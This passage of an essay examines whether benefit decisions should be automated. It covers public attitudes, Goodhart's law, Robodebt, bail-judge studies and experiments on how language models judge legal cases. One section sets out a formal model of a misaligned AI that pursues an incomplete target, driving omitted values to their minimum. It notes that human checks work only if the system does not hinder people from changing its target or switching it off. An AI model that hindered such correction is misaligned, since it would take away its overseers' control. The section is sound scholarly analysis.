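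Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents, and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. This is a strong argument against having humans decide everything, but it doesn't support replacing judges with machines, because whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact, like whether a patient has a tumour.

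The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But people disagree about what makes a decision better. If Susienka is right, a decision can be worse because nobody who understood it took responsibility for it, even if the result is the same. She doesn't want a human to make every decision either, and would let public debate determine which ones are important enough to need one.

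### Objections to maximizing

In a series of online experiments, published in 2021 as *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels studied which decisions people are willing to leave to machines. In one experiment, 706 people imagined that their health insurer was about to hand one of seven decisions to an algorithm, and rated how likely they were to switch insurers, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The average was 1.81 if the algorithm would choose which customers received advertisements, but 3.38 if it would decide whether to cover a prescribed medicine. In general, people were more likely to want to leave if the decision involved their moral convictions.

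In two other experiments, with 201 and 405 people, Dietvorst and Bartels told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. People still favoured the human more strongly when the decision seemed more of a moral one, which suggests that they weren't simply expecting the algorithm to make more mistakes.

Dietvorst and Bartels suspected that people were objecting to maximizing, which means pursuing a chosen outcome and ignoring everything else. They asked 1,605 people about the decision on prescribed medicines. Some of them read that the insurer would train the decision-maker, whether a new employee or an algorithm, to consider only measurable costs and benefits. These were the average ratings for switching insurers, leaving out people who failed a comprehension check:

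| Decision-maker | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People disliked the employee much more if she was trained to maximize. The difference between the algorithm and the employee fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so about half of the extra hostility to the algorithm seems to come from how people expected it to decide. The other half may not show that they wanted a human for her own sake, because Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect an employee to consider other things even after such training.

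So people may care more about the leniency they expect from a caseworker than about her being human. However, the experiments used imaginary decisions by an insurance company. Claimants at the hardship office can't switch to another office, and they might be less suspicious of a public agency than of a company that profits from refusing them.

### Two citizens' juries

Two British citizens' juries gave people much longer to think. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe how 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days in February 2019 listening to experts and discussing three automated systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. Another was as accurate as an expert and gave partial explanations. The third was more accurate than an expert and explained almost nothing.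 The jurors voted on which system to use in four situations:

| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The votes closely fit the contrast between diagnosis and sentencing. But all three systems were automated, so the jurors weren't choosing between a machine and a person. Many of their reasons for wanting explanations were also practical ones that someone who cared only about results could give. For example, explanations could help people improve their prospects or help experts find biases in the system.

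A group of jurors said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is a good point about patients who get a kidney, but those who don't might have more questions.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the juries' findings as more ambivalent than the official report did. The votes offer some support for this, since 33 of the 36 jurors voted for the system that explained almost nothing, but 13 thought it was at least fairly important to explain a transplant decision to the patient. The choice they faced is also dated, because language models can now write a fluent explanation of almost any decision, though it may not give the real reason.

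### Job applicants who chose the machine

The jurors had nothing personal at stake, unlike the job applicants in a large experiment in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs. It received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, 67,056 of them were eligible and entered the experiment. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Of those who chose, 78% picked the AI.

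Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The two groups rated their interviews as about equally fair. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but 3.3% of survey respondents in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. In a revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. After the original study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.

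This counts against the view that people need a human to listen to them. But a human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, and the applicants knew this. They accepted a machine as an interviewer, which doesn't show that they would have accepted a hiring decision from one. Nevada's plan would do nearly the opposite, since software would weigh the evidence after the hearing.

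Convenience may explain much of the choice, since applicants could talk to the AI whenever they liked, even right after being invited. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% of those with a choice still picked the AI. But about 5% of the interviews assigned to the AI ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to one.

Applicants may also have chosen tactically. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes a follow-up by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi, in which applicants choose the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. Employers can then infer something about applicants from their choice. In the model, this leaves weaker applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. If the hardship office offered claimants a choice, it would have to be careful about what officials inferred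 from it. If officials came to think that people with weak claims ask for a human, claimants with strong claims might be afraid to ask.

The review of AI in hiring also reports two 2026 studies of how applicants react after a rejection. Those rejected by an AI reacted better to the organization if a human manager then reviewed the decision. These studies are closer to the hardship office's situation because they concern people who have been turned down and might want somebody to look again.

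### What acceptance can show

A decision process can be legitimate in the sense that people accept it, or in the sense that they ought to. Surveys and experiments are good evidence of whether people accept it. If claimants find the hardship system degrading, they may ignore its decisions, appeal in large numbers or never apply, and the office should want to know this before it spends any money.

Showing that people ought to accept a process is much harder. Claimants who have only dealt with rude officials might prefer a machine because they have never had a decent hearing. The lower rate of reported discrimination with the AI interviewer suggests that some people may like machines partly because other people have treated them badly. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Susienka likewise thinks this result should make us ask how we came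 to trust each other so little. People can also reject a machine for bad reasons, as Flint's residents may have done.

Acceptance would matter more if the value of a human decision depended partly on convention. Taking off your hat shows respect only where people see it that way. If having a person decide is like that, it may stop mattering as people get used to machines, and The Regulatory Review suggests the public's preference for human decisions may fade. But Susienka thinks respect requires someone who understands what is at stake, and a change in convention can't provide that understanding. Her view implies that even if an office always decided correctly, a claimant could lose something important without ever missing it. Welfarists will doubt that this is a loss, and a survey of claimants couldn't prove them wrong.

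## What optimisation does to values left out of the target

People in all four camps need to know what would in fact happen to hearings if the target of the hardship office's system left them out. The system might ignore hearings, which could be harmless because they would go on much as before. Or it might cut them to free staff time for something the target does include. In that case, the better the system meets its target, the more damage it will do.

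### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. Suppose the hardship office finds that its best caseworkers face the fewest appeals, and starts paying a bonus for having few. Caseworkers could earn it by deciding claims better, or by giving claimants a longer appeal form so that fewer of them appeal.

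*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could affect this bonus. A caseworker with very few appeals may have been lucky, so rewarding the lowest number partly rewards luck. A fall in the appeal rate from 10% to 8% may reflect better decisions, but a rate of zero probably means that claimants have given up. A longer form reduces appeals without improving any decisions, because appeals result from bad decisions rather than cause them. And a caseworker who wants the bonus can talk claimants out of appealing.

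Hearings could disappear for a different reason, which is that nobody had included them in the target. This could happen even if the office had a perfect measure of how well it processes claims.

### A target that names only some values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this danger mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model makes five assumptions:

1. The world has L attributes that people care about. More of each is better, so total value, U, rises with every one of them.
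2. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some. At the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another.
3. Each attribute has a floor, below which it can't fall.
4. The target includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
5. The system keeps changing the world until the target is as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the target, so it wouldn't have settled. This reasoning doesn't rely on a notion of total value, so even pluralists who doubt that mercy and speed can be added into a total can accept it.

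Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since the gains elsewhere could be worth more. Their second result gives two conditions under which the system will eventually push total value below any given level, however low. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the feasible states with at least a given value must always form a compact set.) Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring total value below the given level. The result then holds whichever attributes the designers include and however the system searches.

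The first condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C measures the use of resources. In other words, it is the extra value from a little more of the attribute, divided by the extra resources this takes. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the system ends up spending more and more on things that people already have plenty of. (The proof also assumes that the attributes contribute to value and use resources independently of each other, and that none of them ever becomes almost free.)

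Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the target. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The total could rise to 20, with 5 for everything. But the target is highest when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, total value likewise rises at first, then levels off and falls.

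### Thirty minutes of staff time

Suppose the hardship office has automated part of its work and has 30 minutes of staff time left for each claim. It spends *s* minutes processing the claim and *h* minutes on a hearing. The true value of this work is √s + √h, but the office measures only √s. Each extra minute spent on either task adds less value than the one before.

| Processing (minutes) | Hearing (minutes) | Measured value, √s | True value, √s + √h |
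|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.24 | 7.24 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.87 | 7.75 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.00 | 7.24 |
| 29 | 1 | 5.39 | 6.39 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

A manager who sees only the measured value sees it rise at every step. At first the total value rises too, because moving one minute from the hearing to processing adds about 0.21 to the value of processing and takes about 0.10 from the value of the hearing. Once each has 15 minutes, moving more time to processing lowers the total, and at 25 minutes of processing the total is back where it started. The last minute moved does by far the most harm. It adds 0.09 to the value of processing and takes 1 from the value of the hearing, a net loss larger than the total gain from the first ten minutes moved.

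Hearings fall to zero minutes, as the first result predicts. They can't get any shorter, so the loss is limited and the true value never falls below 5.48. Most things an office might neglect also have a lower limit, though reaching it may be terrible. If nobody finds out about the woman's violent husband, she could be killed.

Abolishing the hearings doesn't necessarily leave the office worse off than before, either. If processing mattered three times as much, the true value would be 3√s + √h. It would rise from 11.71 to 16.43 without any hearings, only about 5% below the best possible result of 17.32, which keeps three minutes for a hearing. So the model shows that optimisation pushes time away from hearings, but the office still needs to know how much a hearing is worth to tell whether the result is worse than keeping the caseworkers.

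### Which values are at risk

The proof assumes that the omitted values compete with the target for resources. At the hardship office, hearings take staff time, and leniency costs money, which matters if the target includes savings. But printing an official's name on a letter costs almost nothing, so removing it would do little to improve the target, although answering claimants' calls to that official would take staff time. Faster payment may even benefit a claimant's dignity.

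The system must also be able to move the resources. Software that only scores claims can't shorten a hearing, but its managers can, and they have a reason to if their superiors judge them by processing alone. Goodhart was writing about governments, and an office that uses only paper files could crowd out its hearings by rewarding caseworkers for the number of files they close. Automation may do this faster and more thoroughly, especially if some of those caseworkers would have kept listening despite the incentive.

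### Stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting anything outside the target, so that every gain in the target is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown. It can also be too cautious. If the hardship office had been required to keep its 25-minute hearings, it could not have cut them to 15 minutes, which was an improvement.

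The other remedy is for people to check on the system at regular intervals, then change the target or switch the system off. This doesn't help in the worst case, in which the system does great damage to an omitted value for a tiny gain in the target. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices other things only when doing so helps the target. They prove that people can then make steady progress by repeatedly targeting whatever has the highest sensitivity at the time, provided that the system doesn't change the world faster than they can react or hinder them from changing the target.

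In the example, the hardship office would target processing until another minute of it did no more good than another minute of hearing. The office would need to know only which use of the next minute would do more good, not the total value of its hearings. It could get some evidence by giving randomly chosen claimants hearings of different lengths, but the comparison would still be difficult without a measure of a hearing's value.

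Combining the remedies works best in theory. If people always target the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed, the world moves towards the best possible state. But this requires the assumptions behind both remedies to hold at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that consider limiting how hard a system pursues an imperfect target. Engineers can also give a system several targets, as long as somebody can name them.

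Including every value in the target may not be enough if the weights are slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can stay at a stepping stone or move on to its real goal. The stepping stone has no value of its own, but the target mistakenly assigns it a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it gets the highest average reward by staying at the stepping stone. Similarly, if a hardship office gave its staff a little credit for every letter they sent, they might send letters instead of helping applicants.

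### Health spending as a stand-in for health

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, many systems use software to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and patients' doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

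The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much patients would cost, and it predicted this well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, even though the algorithm didn't use race.

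The disparity arose because health systems spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately was therefore bound to underestimate the needs of Black patients. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients in the group selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

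They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Predicting flare-ups made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors could overrule the original algorithm, but they corrected much less of the disparity than a better proxy would have. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, no longer relying on cost alone reduced the bias by 84%.

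This case only partly fits the model. The programme had limited places, and some went to healthier patients when sicker ones needed them. But spending had been a poor guide to Black patients' needs long before anyone made it a target. Goodhart's law would apply more directly if hospitals began to profit from high scores, because they might then order more tests to raise them.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) explains that the system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government could claim that it had paid too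 much.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and goes on benefits. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 every fortnight since she lost her job. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. An expert witness to the later public inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

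Before Robodebt, government employees investigated such discrepancies to see whether there had been an overpayment. The new system presumed there had been one, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. People who disagreed had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with records from seven years earlier, and if someone didn't reply, the system passed them to a debt collector. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

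The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. It had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia called this "a massive failure of public administration". Many people told the court about money troubles, anxiety and the shame of being treated as cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that she said he didn't owe.

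The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful as the government used it, and that the savings the government had predicted were not real. The government had continued the scheme for almost three years after it drew heavy public criticism. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in a statement on the report. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission also thought that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Its 57 recommendations included more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and proper consultation with front-line staff. The Commission also wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise.

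The scheme also lost money. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that it cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, which included A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the debts the government withdrew, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to demand.

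### Bad measurement or a bad aim?

Defenders of efficiency can reply that neither case counts against them. The health algorithm used the wrong number, and a different number made it fairer. Robodebt made factual errors about how much people had earned in a particular fortnight. The woman who lost her job needed somebody to look at her payslips, not mercy from the government. Robodebt also wasn't efficient, since it produced false debts and lost money.

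Robodebt also depended on misconduct by people, which strengthens the reply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, a senior official, intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal for Cabinet, as Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the failure was in human judgment about what the machine could do. An honest department with accurate income records could have automated much of the work without these results.

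The wish to save money, then, helps explain why officials chose such a bad measure for Robodebt, though the scheme was not the natural result of that wish. Averaging was cheap because it let the government skip the investigation that would have exposed the method's errors. The government also saved staff time by making people on benefits search for old payslips, and their time didn't appear in its accounts. In this respect Robodebt closely resembles the model, since the government improved its own figures by using up other people's time. Health spending was a similarly convenient measure because insurers already had the data.

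Better proxies don't remove the danger either. An algorithm that counts chronic conditions still leaves out whether a patient has help at home, and hospitals could learn to record more conditions. Each improvement in the target makes the remaining omissions smaller or less important, which may be good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results don't imply that an incomplete target is always worse than what came before it.

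Efficiency gains don't in themselves destroy the omitted values. Suppose new software lets the hardship office's staff do two minutes' worth of processing in one, so that the true value of their time is √(2s) + √h. If the office keeps its 25-minute hearings, the value rises from 7.24 to 8.16 and no claimant loses anything. If it spends 20 minutes on processing and 10 on the hearing, the value rises to 9.49. If it measures only processing and abolishes the hearings, the value is 7.75. That is still above 7.24, so a manager who compared this year with last year would see an improvement, even though claimants had missed out on most of the possible gain. If every agency a claimant dealt with also abolished its hearings, she might have nobody to talk to at any of them.

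## Whether human discretion protects the values it is credited with

Abolishing hearings deprives claimants of mercy only if caseworkers have been showing it. If the hardship office's caseworkers recognise only 1,000 of its 4,000 unusual claims as unusual, the other 3,000 claimants would lose no leniency. This doesn't matter to people who value a human decision whatever its quality, but anyone who defends caseworkers for their mercy or attention to context needs evidence that they show it.

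### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Some of the best evidence comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again, and recommended jail for the riskiest 16%. The judges released 54% of those people anyway, and jailed 12% of the people whom the algorithm would have released. So out of every 100 defendants, judges were more lenient than the algorithm with about nine and harsher with about ten.

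A judge who releases more people than the algorithm would isn't necessarily mistaken, since she may be more reluctant to jail anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Some of those people had been jailed, so, as in the bail simulation, the records didn't show what they would have done.

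To fill this gap, Angelova and colleagues again relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, her cases showed almost directly how that whole group behaved. Where no judge had done so, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the whole group's misconduct rate. They repeated this for other scores. The method assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond most of the points, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

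The line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Among the 83% whom the judges released, the rate was higher, at 15.9%. If these figures are right, only about 9% of the people the judges jailed would have missed court or been arrested again. The margin of error on that estimate is wide, but the judges seem to have often jailed the wrong people.

When the judges departed from the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done at the same release rate. On average, their departures raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

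The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their decisions. They weren't noticeably more experienced than their colleagues and overruled the algorithm about as often. The only clear difference in background was that they were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in much the same way but differed in how they used other information.

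The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or who lived out of state, though neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges did not react this way. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. The better judges also relied less on money bail and more often ordered conditions such as drug treatment.

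These comparisons are only suggestive, because Angelova and colleagues couldn't identify the better judges with much certainty. But they indicate that paying attention to a person's circumstances can make a decision more accurate. The hardship office would probably have trouble finding caseworkers who do this well, since neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges did.

The bail study tests the discretion of judges who spent little time with defendants. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before they saw the defendant, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker who talks to the woman with the violent husband for half an hour may learn things that no report contains.

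Like the bail simulation, the study can't show when a judge was being merciful. If a judge released a risky defendant because his children had nobody else to look after them, and he then missed court, the study counted her decision as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues looked for hidden aims by analysing defendants separately by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, but none of these groupings separates defendants with dependants from those without.

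Still, mercy towards defendants can't explain why judges jailed so many people needlessly, and most of the estimated cost of their discretion came from this severity. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. Replacing the judges' choices with the algorithm's, at the same release rates, would prevent about $2.8 million in harm from misconduct.

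### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame may be one reason for such severity. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied Kentucky judges who already saw a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

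Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50% relative to high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions near the border between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom the predictions could hardly have given judges new information.

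Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, though they don't show what the judges were thinking. If the explanation is right, some judges had been withholding leniency to protect themselves.

A hardship caseworker might likewise refuse a deserving claimant because she is afraid of approving a fraudulent claim. If software recommended payment, she would be less exposed to blame for a mistake, but leniency would be riskier for her if it recommended refusal. So an office that lets software recommend refusals and keeps caseworkers to sign them off may lose much of the leniency it meant to preserve. Sharing the blame also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the decision.

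### Staff who noticed wrong scores

An older study of child protection is more encouraging about human judgment. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to children in each report. Staff decided which reports to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss those in the highest risk category. Because of a technical fault, the formula sometimes used the wrong data and staff saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether staff would notice the errors.

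Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had probably noticed that the score didn't match other information, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

The errors were mostly small, and a corrected score doesn't prove whether a child was in danger. The study shows that staff could often recognise a faulty score, but not that they made better decisions overall. This fits the bail results, because people might be good at noticing when a machine has the wrong facts and still do harm by second-guessing it in ordinary cases. The hardship office might do better to send caseworkers the claims where its records conflict with the claimant's account than to let them overrule the system whenever they like.

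### A remorseful defendant

Mercy also requires an official to respond to the person in front of her. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the court and showed no remorse. The judges also read a non-binding precedent that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. Sympathy for the defendant had a statistically significant effect on their decisions, while the precedent did not.

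In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, running each of the four versions 25 times. GPT-4o generally followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time. About 90% of law students in a follow-up experiment also upheld it, but only about 40% of the judges did.

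Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its written reasons then often mentioned the defendant's later good works, but described them as irrelevant to his guilt.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Sympathy had no such effect in a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. A court had assessed the injured passenger's pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, while Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a strict rule that chose the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard that favoured the state where both people lived.

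GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, but they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

Results for other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Did sympathy help the war-crimes defendant? | Followed the law in the accident case |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Yes | 52% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
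| GPT-4.1 | At one of two settings | 50% |
| o4-mini | No | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No; it hurt him at one of two settings | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 100% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, even when the rule depended on where the accident happened. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out within months of each other, and every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently again.

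The judges' departures from the law were partly systematic. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the strict rule and 17 under the looser standard, which gave them more discretion. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. But other judges may have mixed up where she lived. Posner and Saran also doubt that the looser standard has only one correct answer. If it has more than one, the judges made fewer errors than the 52% figure suggests.

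### Law or justice, but not both

A good caseworker would presumably give some weight to the deadline and some to the reason a claimant missed it. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested whether language models strike this balance. Its six experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the rules against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

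Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people. The models also varied far less than people from one decision to the next, which would reduce noise at the hardship office. Neither instruction would give the office what it wants, because under one the models would refuse the woman with the violent husband because of her savings, and under the other they might pay anyone with a sad story.

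*AI and the Law*, from Bar-Ilan University, reports related experiments on contracts. When the other party was in real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both morally right and legally correct.

Other models might give different advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions in which five models advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the scenario, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. An office that replaces its caseworkers with a single model will eliminate most of their disagreements, but its claimants' outcomes may depend on which model it happened to buy.

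### Mercy or bias

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture whether we would want law students to be judges. He and Saran argue that GPT-4o can't have been better than the judges in the war-crimes case, because it decided like the students. This inference seems hasty, because students may be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm, even though they know much less about running a trial or handling a difficult witness.

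Posner and Saran make the stronger argument that no law anticipates every case, so judges need some freedom to avoid terrible results. But their argument supports departing from a rule only when there is a good reason to.

Some differences between judges have a legitimate explanation. *Man and machine* points out that lenient and severe judges may disagree about which kind of mistake is worse, though ideology can also distort how they read the evidence. But being lenient with everybody is a general policy rather than mercy, which responds to something about the particular person.

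An official who departs from a rule shows mercy rather than bias if the decision rests on facts that bear on how the person ought to be treated, and if the official would do the same for anyone else in that position. For a hardship claimant, the relevant facts include how badly she needs the money, who depends on her and whether she could have followed the rule. Her accent and how the caseworker's previous appointment went are irrelevant.

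The office could test this by giving its caseworkers invented claims that differ in only one fact. Suppose they excuse 30% of late claims from people without children and 60% of otherwise identical claims from people with two small children, which looks like mercy. If they also excuse 30% of badly written claims and 50% of well-written ones with the same content, they are favouring educated people too. The office could run the same claims through its software, which may have biases of its own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that language models were less prone than people to let one good impression affect the rest of a judgment, but more prone to judge someone favourably for being a victim.

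Some facts are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Remorse, for example, seems relevant to how severely a court should punish a man, but much less so to whether he committed the crime. The office should decide which facts ought to count before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to describe whatever its caseworkers do as mercy.

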